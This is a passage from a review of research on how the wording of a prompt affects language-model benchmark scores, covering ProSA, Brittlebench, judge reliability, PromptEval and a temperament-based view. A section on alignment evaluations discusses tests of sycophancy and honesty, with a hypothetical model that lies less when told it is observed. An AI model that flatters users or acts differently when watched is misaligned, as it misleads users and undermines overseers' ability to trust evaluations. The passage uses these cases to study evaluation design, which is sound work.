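They tested eight open instruction-tuned models from the Llama3, Qwen1.5, InternLM2 and Mistral families on four benchmarks:

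- CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge
- ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice questions about elementary science
- MATH, which has problems from high-school competitions
- HumanEval, which has programming problems

Each model answered every question under twelve handwritten prompts, three in each of four styles, with greedy decoding. Some prompts simply presented the question, while others gave the model a role, added emotional encouragement or specified the output format. The MATH prompts included four solved examples, while those for the other three tests had none. For MATH, a second language model extracted the final answers, which reduced the risk of marking a correct answer wrong because of its format.

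On every benchmark except MATH, models with higher average scores tended to have lower PSS. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, since high accuracy limits how large PSS can be. On MATH, all eight models did poorly and showed some sensitivity. A model's sensitivity could also vary by task. Qwen1.5-14B, for example, was robust on CommonsenseQA but had the highest PSS of all the models on MATH.

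Zhuo and colleagues also ran two commercial models on HumanEval. The last column of this table shows each PSS divided by the highest value possible at that accuracy.

| Model | Average accuracy | PSS | Share of highest possible PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 0.15 | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 0.14 | 36% |
| Llama3-70B | 70.8% | 0.07 | 16% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 57.9% | 0.15 | 28% |
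| Llama3-8B | 54.7% | 0.10 | 18% |

When given the same problem with two randomly chosen prompts, GPT-4o solved it with only one of them about 15% of the time. Llama3-70B did so about half as often, although it solved fewer problems overall. Correcting for accuracy makes the difference larger.

To find out why, Zhuo and colleagues looked at individual problems. Both models solved the easier ones under all twelve prompts. On harder problems, Llama3-70B tended to fail whatever the prompt, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some prompts and failed under others. Zhuo and colleagues describe this as a choice between "unstable geniuses" and "stable mediocrities".

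Sensitivity scores can make the clearly more useful model look worse, which is a difficulty for the defect view. Suppose GPT-4o solves a hard problem under four of the twelve prompts and Llama3-70B never solves it. GPT-4o then gets a sensitivity score of 0.48 on that problem, and Llama3-70B gets zero. A supporter of the defect view could reply that the four successes prove GPT-4o can solve the problem, so the eight failures are faults. But the problem might also lie at the edge of the model's ability, where almost any small change decides the result.

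### Solved examples and confidence

Adding solved examples to the prompt made models less sensitive to its wording. Zhuo and colleagues tested four Qwen1.5 models, with 7 to 110 billion parameters, on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, using zero, one, three, five or seven examples. PSS, their measure of prompt sensitivity, fell for all four models, mostly with the first example. On ARC-Challenge, it fell noticeably even though accuracy hardly improved, so higher accuracy alone does not explain the drop. Examples may help by showing the model what form of answer the tester expects.

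Zhuo and colleagues also measured how confident three models were on each CommonsenseQA question by averaging the probability of the model's most probable answer token across the twelve prompts. In all three models, confidence fell as PSS rose. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity reflects how confident the model is.

Greedy decoding explains part of this link, because a small shift in probability can change the answer when the top option has only a narrow lead. Confidence can help a developer predict which questions are sensitive to rewording, but it doesn't explain why rewording shifts the probabilities.

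### Larger and more recent models

There would be less reason to treat sensitivity as a serious defect if it went away in larger models. The results in *ProSA* are mixed, although its abstract describes larger models as more robust. Llama3-70B had the lowest PSS averaged over the four benchmarks, but the next lowest were two much smaller models, InternLM2-7B and Llama3-8B. The Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. The tests with solved examples fit the abstract's claim better. On CommonsenseQA, the Qwen1.5 models had similar PSS without examples, but the larger ones became less sensitive than the smaller ones as the number of examples grew.

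Romanou and colleagues designed *Brittlebench* partly to test the assumption that frontier models have outgrown the problem. They ran GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and made four kinds of change to the questions:

- Word-level changes include typos, split or merged words, extra spaces and the removal of short common words.
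- Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Additions give the model a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the grammar or both.

The table gives average accuracy on the original questions and the percentage points lost under the most damaging change of each kind. The prompts contained no solved examples.

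| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level changes | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
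| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 10 points, and model size made little difference. Padding hardly affected the two commercial models, but they had no clear advantage over open models on word-level changes. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the language more standard and therefore easier for a model. If so, paraphrases by real users could lower accuracy more.

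The word-level results call for some caution because the default settings give every word a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than most people's. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B fell fairly steadily as typos became more common, so one or two errors in an ordinary message should reduce accuracy less than the table shows.

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation, so its scores are a poor guide to its best performance. They treat the results as a lower limit. In this setting, GPT-5 scored lower on the original questions than Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

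In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, asking the model to reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly more robust. Reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but three of the most damaging word-level changes to the prompt still lowered the model's score by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 points without reasoning.

Solved examples gave less protection than the *ProSA* results might suggest. With examples in the prompt, the damage from quotation marks fell from 6.7 to 4.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 16.5 to 27.3 for Qwen3-8B. The damage from typos also rose for Qwen3-32B, from 7.5 to 18.3 points. Damage from two changes can also add up. On the MMLU benchmark, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the result depended on the order of the changes.

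These losses were uneven enough that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks altered the ranking most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompts had no examples.

To compare the effect of wording with the effect of question difficulty, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's marks into two parts. One part comes from differences between questions, since some are consistently harder than others. The other comes from differences between versions of the same question. Their brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total. For a single benchmark, it is

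brittleness = average of a(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − p)]

where a is the share of versions of a question that the model gets right, and p is its overall accuracy. This is the same quantity as PSS divided by its highest possible value, so the last column of the HumanEval table above also gives brittleness scores. For several benchmarks together, Romanou and colleagues add up each part before dividing.

Brittleness, the share of the variation in a model's marks attributed to the form of the question, was about 50% for most of the open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. This measure depends heavily on which changes the tester includes, and frequent typos will raise it. It is also an upper limit, because it may include some random variation.

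Models made different errors when they had to write code. Word-level changes made performance on HumanEval collapse almost completely, because models copied the damage into their programs. Given a prompt with split words, one model wrote the line "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which has the right logic but can't run. Romanou and colleagues count this as brittleness, but spaces are part of the syntax of code, so splitting a word in a programming prompt is a less trivial change than splitting one in ordinary English.

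### Open-ended requests

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so testers need another way to tell whether rewording a request has made the answer worse. Zhuo and colleagues had an LLM judge compare each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model and grade it between 0 and 1. They tested five open models on 805 requests from AlpacaEval and 500 harder ones from Arena Hard, using the original wording and two rewrites.

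For comparison, they measured the average difference in quality between Llama3-8B's and Llama3-70B's answers to the same request, which was 0.167 on AlpacaEval and 0.275 on Arena Hard.

On AlpacaEval, PSS for the five models was between 0.013 and 0.036. Rewording a request changed answer quality 8% to 22% as much as switching between the two Llama models did. On Arena Hard, PSS was between 0.249 and 0.266, or 91% to 97% of the reference value for switching models. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the wording of a difficult request affected answer quality almost as much as the choice between an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model.

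The judge may partly explain the Arena Hard result. Its scale had only five grades, and Zhuo and colleagues don't report how often regrading an answer would change its grade. Inconsistent grading would raise both PSS and the reference value and bring them closer together.

Sensitivity also varied by subject. Zhuo and colleagues sorted the Arena Hard requests into 20 groups and found the least sensitivity in groups that draw on established knowledge, such as business advice and IT problems. Data visualization and scripting were among the most sensitive. These tasks require long answers and some creativity, so the model makes more choices that a change in wording can affect.

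In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of open-ended requests. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks including programming, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times. A single model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and Grok 4 Fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

Instructions with higher average grades also had steadier grades. Xie and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

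mean grade = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation across the eleven versions

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in mean grades between instructions. Xie and colleagues call it a "scaling law" and conclude that testers should report prompt sensitivity as a basic part of a model's capability instead of averaging it out as noise.

A relationship like this can arise without any deeper cause, because one bad answer lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. If ten answers score 90 and the eleventh scores 10, the mean falls from 90 to 83 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 23. The judge was also instructed to use the full range of grades and to give different grades even for subtle differences, which increased the spread.

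Some of the rewrites changed the request. One type made the instructions vaguer and more open-ended, and another surrounded them with irrelevant facts. The judge graded every answer against the original instruction, so a sensible answer to a vaguer prompt could lose marks for doing what that prompt allowed.

Xie and colleagues next found that the instructions with high and steady grades used more technical terms, such as "algorithm", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". They built a program that adds both features to a prompt and tested it on six kinds of task. For programming requests, the mean grade rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7.

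Grades became steadier in all six kinds of task, but the mean fell in two of them, from 78.9 to 72.6 in creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 in health. The program also changed what the user was asking for. In one example, it turned a request for a function that sorts a list into a request that names the QuickSort method. The new prompt permits fewer answers, so they naturally vary less. Much of the variation in this study may therefore come from requests that left the model a lot of freedom. Such variation is weaker evidence of a defect than a wrong answer to a clear question.

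### Medical questions

The argument that a reworded question should get the same answer is most persuasive where a wrong answer can hurt someone. Alkaeed describes a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original question, but when the sentence structure changed, it chose pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), which calls for different treatment.

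Alkaeed tested five older models (GPT-3.5, Llama3 and three models adapted to medicine) on reworded questions from MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions. One type of change replaced medical terms with synonyms, and another rearranged or rephrased the sentences. Each type was tested on 100 questions. The models adapted to medicine were not clearly less sensitive to the changes. The share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and 94.2% with rephrasing for GPT-3.5, and from 99.1% to 96.1% and 93.3% for BioLlama3, a medical version of Llama3.

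These results do not fully support Alkaeed's conclusion that medical models are unsafe because small changes in phrasing can produce harmful outputs. The percentages measure how many responses were valid, but Alkaeed presents them as accuracy in the conclusion. The other main measures compare the wording of an answer with a reference text, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such comparisons can miss a negation or the stage of a disease. Some of the substitutions are also wrong. One listed example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used to do it).

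The results for ClinicalBERT and BioBERT are another reason for doubt. These models turn text into numerical representations for other programs to use and don't normally write replies, yet they are reported to have followed instructions more than 97% of the time on the original prompts. The study also cites evidence of greater stability from a 2024 test by Bolton and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on clinical questions stayed at 0.84 after three changes to individual characters.

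### Which frontier models researchers have tested

Of these studies, only *Brittlebench* tests recent commercial models with many kinds of prompt changes. It covers GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 but no Gemini model, and it doesn't test GPT-5 with its full reasoning. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests the large open models Nemotron-3-120B and GPT-OSS-120B by paraphrasing the answer options in multiple-choice questions.

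Tests of newer commercial models are narrower. The legal study tested GPT-5.4 with only two prompts on the task where its "yes" rate fell sharply. *AlienBench* (2026) tests originality by prompting models to imagine a creature from another planet. It includes results for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash under the original prompt and five rewordings, with ten responses to each rewording.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average novelty score of 4.26 under the original wording, but 6.57 when the prompt asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth". Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 3.20 to 5.40. Claude scored higher than Gemini under these two wordings, Gemini scored higher under three others, and they tied under the sixth. Someone comparing the models with a single prompt could therefore have found either one more original, depending on the wording. However, averages of ten responses are rough,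 and a less original creature is not a mistake in the way a wrong diagnosis is.

Rewording doesn't always have a measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines how often models put the subject of a decision first. Two other models checked each paraphrase and accepted 262 of 285. Four models then answered each accepted paraphrase four times, and none showed a statistically reliable change in its overall choices. The screening may have contributed to this result by removing paraphrases that changed the question. But the test compares overall rates, so changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

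## The view that sensitivity comes largely from the test

A scoring rule can mark down a correct answer because of its form. One common rule for questions about stories counts the words an answer shares with the answer key. If the key has "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of two words matches, so the answer gets half marks. A new template that leads the model to spell out numbers will therefore lower its score, even though its answers are still right.

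In September 2025, Hua and colleagues argued that errors like this account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research. In their view, researchers have mistaken changes in the form of the answers for instability in the models.

### What changes with a different scoring method

To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each. They scored the results with an LLM judge and, where a suitable rule existed, with heuristics. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral). The other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also served as the judge.

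The multiple-choice templates labelled the options with letters, bracketed letters or numbers. Some ended with only a cue such as "Response:", while others specified a fixed sentence for the answer, such as "I have chosen option [choice]".

For these questions, the heuristic compared the probabilities of the options, which can go wrong when the template asks for a sentence. A model that follows the instruction puts almost all of its probability on the sentence's first word, "I", and the small probabilities left for the options may poorly predict which one it would choose.

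On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under heuristic scoring ranged from 25%, which is chance level with four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. When the judge marked the written answers instead, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Gemma-2 could therefore answer most of the questions under every template, and the very low scores came from the scoring method.

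The model rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, with the same models in both columns. The last column gives perfect agreement in a separate check, in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, heuristics | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same result under all 12 templates |
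|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | No rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows compare the four open models. With four models, an average of 0.92 would result if 60% of template pairs ranked them in the same order and the rest differed by one swap between adjacent models.

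MATH shows that a test can be stable without an LLM judge. Its heuristic uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, so it accepts a correct answer in many forms. The problem is therefore rules that reject equivalent answers, rather than fixed rules in general.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, to see whether developers had simply fixed the problem in newer ones. With the judge, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.14 to 0.02, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. This casts doubt on some of the largest effects reported earlier. Sclar and colleagues found a 76-point gap between formats for another Llama-2 model, and they also scored it by option probabilities. Hua and colleagues did not rescore those results, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain with a judge.

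### Whether the judge is reliable

An LLM judge could make a model look stable by accepting too many answers. To check for this, Hua and colleagues had three students mark 3,600 answers, covering 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. The judge's marks closely matched the students' majority marks, with a kappa of 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed less with one another.

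Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the rank correlation on ARC-Challenge, but it lowered the standard deviation for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 0.020 when it judged its own answers to 0.005.

The judge is itself a language model with a prompt, so it may be sensitive to wording too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, took up this question in response to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the judging instructions, and ran each version twice. They could then subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency from the effect of the wording:

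effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording

Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, and after allowing for this, only the losses on coherence and truth were clearly above the 2-point threshold for a meaningful effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the structure of their instruction pairs but had no independent reader confirm that both versions call for the same judgement.

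In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) also found that judges were more consistent on factual tasks. They gave five models five wordings of each judging prompt. Average agreement between wordings, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence, 0.47 for whether it was correct, and 0.28 for the overall quality of open-ended responses. Repeating the same prompt gave 0.89.

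These findings barely weaken Hua and colleagues' main result. Their judge only had to compare answers with an answer key, and its instructions were the same for all twelve templates, so the wording of those instructions couldn't have caused differences between templates.

The findings matter more for tests without an answer key. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of the judging prompt for AlpacaEval 2.0. The ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of the versions, although the prompts given to the models themselves stayed the same.

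### Stable averages and unstable answers

The case is weaker on harder questions. On GPQA, the rank correlation for the four open models was only 0.50 with the judge. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for all seven models, but a group that includes much stronger models is easier to rank consistently. A tester comparing several small models on GPQA would still get noticeably different rankings from different templates.

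On GPQA, Gemma-2 got the same result under all twelve templates on only 52% of the sampled questions. Over all six benchmarks the figure was 73%, so on about a quarter of the questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Rigid scoring can't explain this, because people marked these answers. Hua and colleagues nevertheless describe the agreement as high and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

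Hua and colleagues' conclusion is more reasonable than the 73% suggests, because perfect agreement tends to fall as testers add templates. The kappa values they report imply that two randomly chosen templates gave different results on at most 16% of the GPQA questions and at most 9% of all the questions. *ProSA* counts a PSS below 0.1 as highly robust, and the 9% figure would meet that standard.

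So switching from one template to another rarely changes a result, but the same set of answers shows that the model gets many questions wrong under at least one template. This matters to someone who needs the model to be right however people ask.

Averages hide these changes because gains and losses cancel out. *Same Question, Different Answers* shows this with paraphrases of the questions themselves. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning, and human annotators accepted 92–98% of a sample of about 1,250 pairs.

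With the original wording, GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Scoring each question by the model's most common result across all wordings gave 52.7%. Yet for 16.5% of the questions, the most common result differed from the result with the original wording, and for 30.8%, at least two wordings gave different results.

Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points after paraphrasing, but up to 23% of questions had a different result. Rigid answer matching is an unlikely cause, since the scoring of mathematical answers, for example, treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. Some of the changes on factual questions may be less serious than a switch between right and wrong, because answers could also be scored as "not attempted".

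*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but it changed 8–23% of the answers. The study calls this disqualifying for clinical use, since the same case should always get the same diagnosis.

Much of the disagreement with Zhuo and colleagues is therefore about what to measure. Hua and colleagues mainly look at average scores and rankings, and they show that better scoring makes both much steadier. PSS compares results on single questions, where some instability remains even with human markers. The scoring objection also applies less to the programming results in *ProSA*, since testers can mark a program by running it, though a template could still affect the score by changing the text around the program.

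Hua and colleagues also tested only one kind of change. Their templates alter the instructions and layout around a question but not the question itself, so the results don't show how typos or paraphrased questions affect models. In the *Brittlebench* tests, Romanou and colleagues had models write the letter of their answer instead of comparing the probabilities of the options, and word-level changes still lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. A typo in the question probably wouldn't make a correct letter harder to recognize, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain the drop.

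### Testing with many prompts

Better scoring removes one source of error, but a tester who uses a single template still can't know whether that template is typical. The usual remedy is to run many prompts and report how the scores are distributed.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued for this view using a large set of paraphrased instructions. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, removed bad paraphrases by hand and kept about 200 per task. For 14 more tasks, they used existing handwritten paraphrases. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another. OpenAI's models usually scored higher with a benchmark's original instructions than on average across the paraphrases, so a published score may overstate how well a model will perform for users.

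Some of these results probably include the scoring errors that Hua and colleagues describe. Mizrahi and colleagues marked the BIG-bench tasks by exact text matching and used the official scoring program for LMentry, a set of simple language tasks. In one LMentry task, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two words was longer. It scored 4% with one wording and 70% after the tester put the two words in quotation marks. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 4% suggests that the program failed to recognize many of the answers.

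The rankings also agreed much better on the 15 tasks where every prompt included an example of the answer format. Mizrahi and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the wordings rank the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings have little in common. W was between 0.63 and 0.87 on those tasks, and between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks. The tasks and the selection of models differed too, so the example may not be the only reason.

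Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary of the scores depends on who will use it:

- A developer who will put every request into one fixed template needs the best score. The developer should then check the winning template on new questions, because it may have won partly by luck.
- A company that presents a new model should report the average score, which shows how well the model copes with different wordings.
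- Someone choosing a model for a chatbot needs both, and can use a combined score.

The formula for the combined score is

combined score = best × [1 − (best − average)]

For example, Falcon-7B had a best score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17 on a rhyming task, which gives a combined score of 0.32. This is almost twice the average, so it is still a high estimate of what a user with an ordinary prompt would get.

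Running hundreds of templates on every question is expensive. Polo and colleagues therefore developed PromptEval, which estimates the scores from a small sample of answers. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who have answered different questions by estimating how hard each question is. In PromptEval, the templates take the place of the students:

1. The program selects a small sample of template-question pairs, so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
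2. It runs the model on these pairs and marks the answers.
3. It estimates a quality value θ for each template and a difficulty value β for each question, using the formula: probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)).
4. It uses the formula to fill in the missing marks and calculates an estimated accuracy for each template.

On MMLU, this method accurately estimated results for 100 templates using only as many answers as it takes to run two templates in full. The tester can then report several points in the distribution. Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. Estimating the extremes takes more answers than estimating the median.

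PromptEval's formula assumes that a good template helps on every question, so it does not allow for templates that suit some questions and not others. Sadrieh found that this interaction between template and question accounted for about half of the variation on individual questions. PromptEval can therefore estimate how much a model's average score varies, but not which of its answers are unstable.

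Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, and the overall averages again varied less than the scores on individual subjects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, however, the gap between the best and worst template averaged about 10 points for most models.

More recent benchmarks combine several of these checks. *Brittlebench* works with a widely used testing program, so other researchers can apply its changes to their own text benchmarks. *AlienBench* reports the rank correlation and the average difference in scores for each pair of wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports how many questions a model gets right under at least one wording and how many under all of them. The first number estimates the model's knowledge, and the second shows how much of that knowledge a user can rely on.

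Some tests still need the probabilities of the options, for example because a base model may not write a usable answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* proposes paraphrasing each option and using the most probable version, so that an option doesn't lose just because it is awkwardly phrased. This raised the probabilities of right and wrong options by similar amounts. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.9 points on one test to a gain of 4.0 on another.

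The same approach works for judges. Subasic and colleagues found that combining verdicts from several judging prompts made the results more robust. A selective version achieved 86% of the benefit of using all five prompts, with about twice the computation of one prompt.

### Why alignment tests need a reworded control

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as people want, for example whether it is honest. Researchers often treat the result as a tendency of the model, but it could also depend on how they happened to word the test.

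In a small experiment in 2026, researchers looked for this problem in 14 models. They tested honesty, willingness to persuade users of a given claim, and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, including new formatting, typos, and changes in tone, sentiment and framing. The researchers ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and LLM judges scored the responses.

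They expected larger models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects, but the results supported neither prediction. Most variations had no consistent effect across models and tests. The clearest exception was presenting a request as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic. More capable models were less affected, but the trend depended largely on a few weak Llama models. Making a request hypothetical also arguably changes what is being asked, so this result may not be prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

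Rewording did have some effect, but its direction was unpredictable. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. Most models showed the same pattern in the other two tests, but less clearly. The experiment used only two or three original prompts per test, and many scores were close to the minimum or maximum, so it can't show how common the problem is.

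Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model lies less when it believes someone is watching. The model lies in 20% of runs with the original prompt, and in 10% after the tester adds a sentence about an observer. That sentence also makes the prompt longer and changes its wording, so a control has to rule out those changes as the cause of the drop.

To separate these effects, the tester needs several rewordings that don't mention an observer, and enough repeats of each to measure random variation. If the model's rate of lying ranges from 8% to 25% across those rewordings, the drop to 10% could easily be due to wording. If the rate stays between 18% and 22%, the mention of an observer is a much more likely explanation.

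## The view that sensitivity is a trait

Jeong doubts that prompt sensitivity always needs to be removed, unlike researchers who want to remove it from the models or from the scores. The Model Temperament Index, which Jeong published in April 2026, treats sensitivity as part of a model's temperament, much as some children startle more easily than others.

### Jeong's argument

Jeong starts from the claim that two equally capable models can differ in how much they adjust their answers to the setting. Benchmarks miss this difference because they score ability. Some researchers have instead given language models personality questionnaires written for people, but a model's description of itself often doesn't match its behaviour. Jeong therefore wants to measure what models do. The ten models in the Index weren't matched for ability, so determining whether sensitivity is separate from ability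 requires other evidence.

Jeong then argues that researchers need to know how much models normally vary before they call any model's behaviour a disorder, just as a doctor needs to know what a normal blood pressure is before calling a reading high. Jeong thinks that studies such as *ProSA* treat sensitivity as a defect too early.

The comparison with blood pressure also weakens Jeong's argument. Doctors treat high blood pressure because it causes strokes and heart attacks, and they treat it even in age groups where most people have it. Similarly, if most models changed their answers whenever a user reworded a question, the behavior would be statistically normal but could still harm users.

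Finally, Jeong argues that the value of sensitivity depends on the job. The Index calls a model with high Reactivity "Fluid", meaning that it adapts readily but may be inconsistent. A model with low Reactivity is "Anchored", which makes it consistent but may stop it from adapting when it should. An insurer sorting claims would probably want an Anchored model, because two customers with the same damage should get the same decision. A tutoring company might prefer a Fluid one that explains fractions more briefly to a child than to a trainee teacher.

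### From disorder to trait

This view grew out of a diagnosis that Jeong withdrew. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposed a science of diagnosing and treating AI models, along the lines of human medicine. Much of the evidence came from Agora-12, a simulated economy in which AI agents trade, negotiate and try to survive on limited resources. Jeong ran four models in it (EXAONE 3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash), and their 720 agents made 24,923 decisions.

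Mistral's results depended heavily on the persona its agents received, with 95% surviving as "Citizens" but only 15% as "Merchants". Claude Haiku's results hardly changed between personas. Jeong first classified Mistral's pattern as a disorder, but later reclassified it as a trait and added a note about the conditions under which it could cause problems. Jeong's reason was that Agora-12 puts agents under pressure, as a treadmill test does to a heart patient. An irregular heartbeat during hard exercise is real, but it doesn't prove that the patient has heart disease.

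A trait becomes a disorder, in Jeong's scheme, only if it meets four conditions at once. Jeong took them from the criteria for personality disorders in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual:

- The pattern appears in many different contexts.
- The model can't adjust it when the situation calls for something else.
- It measurably worsens the model's performance.
- It harms users, other systems or other agents.

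If a model meets only some of these conditions, its record gets a "vulnerability note" instead.

The trait view allows that sensitivity can be harmful, but it sets strict conditions for calling it a disorder. Suppose a model changes its diagnosis when a patient rewords a question, but is steady on every other subject. Its performance is worse and patients may come to harm, but it would get only a vulnerability note because the pattern appears in one context. The label makes little difference to a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis. The conditions also don't specify how much worse the performance has to be.

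Jeong doesn't apply the distinction consistently. *Model Medicine* still lists Mistral as the main example of Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome, even though the reclassification was meant to remove that diagnosis. The paper also gives a second, slightly different set of four conditions, one of which compares a model with its own usual behaviour instead of with other models. Under that condition, a researcher could identify a disorder without knowing what is normal for models in general, but Jeong's argument assumes that such norms are needed.

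*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a collection of 20 case reports on "behavioral disorders" in AI models, includes Mistral's response to personas as a case of "Extreme Persona Sensitivity". Jeong explains that cases in this category need not be pathological, and that they matter because they affect how a model will respond to instructions. Jeong originally planned to include the Temperament Index in *M-CARE*, but moved it to a separate paper because it describes what a model is like, whereas the case reports describe what has gone wrong.

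The size of the Mistral effect is also unclear. Jeong defines the Persona Sensitivity Index as the difference between the best and worst survival rates, and gives Mistral an index of 950. But 95% and 15% differ by 80 points, and no two survival rates can differ by more than 100, so the figure of 950 must be on some other scale.

### What psychologists mean by reactivity

The Index cites research on children's temperament as one of its foundations, and psychologists use the word "reactivity" in that research. In *Temperament and Development* (1977), Alexander Thomas and Stella Chess described nine ways in which children differ, including how strong a stimulus has to be before a child responds and how intense the response is. They argued that no temperament is bad in itself, and that how well a child develops depends on "goodness of fit", the match between the child's temperament and the demands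 of family and school. Jeong makes the same kind of argument about Fluid and Anchored models.

In a 2007 review of temperament research, Mary Rothbart distinguishes reactivity from self-regulation. Reactivity is how quickly and strongly a person's emotions, movements and attention respond to an event, and how long the response takes to fade. Self-regulation consists of the processes that control these responses, such as deliberately shifting attention away from something upsetting.

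Jeong's Reactivity differs from Rothbart's concept, which describes the strength of a response to an event. The Index instead compares a model's responses to two versions of a prompt. A baby who screams at every loud noise is highly reactive in Rothbart's sense but also very consistent. The Index also has no separate score for self-regulation. A model that gives the same answer in a hospital and a boardroom would count as Anchored whether the setting barely affects its internal processing or the processing takes the setting into account and still arrives at the same answer.

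Psychologists also expect temperament to be stable over time. They would not call a child reactive for startling at one noise, and a model's sensitivity would have to be similarly stable to count as a trait.

### Core and Shell

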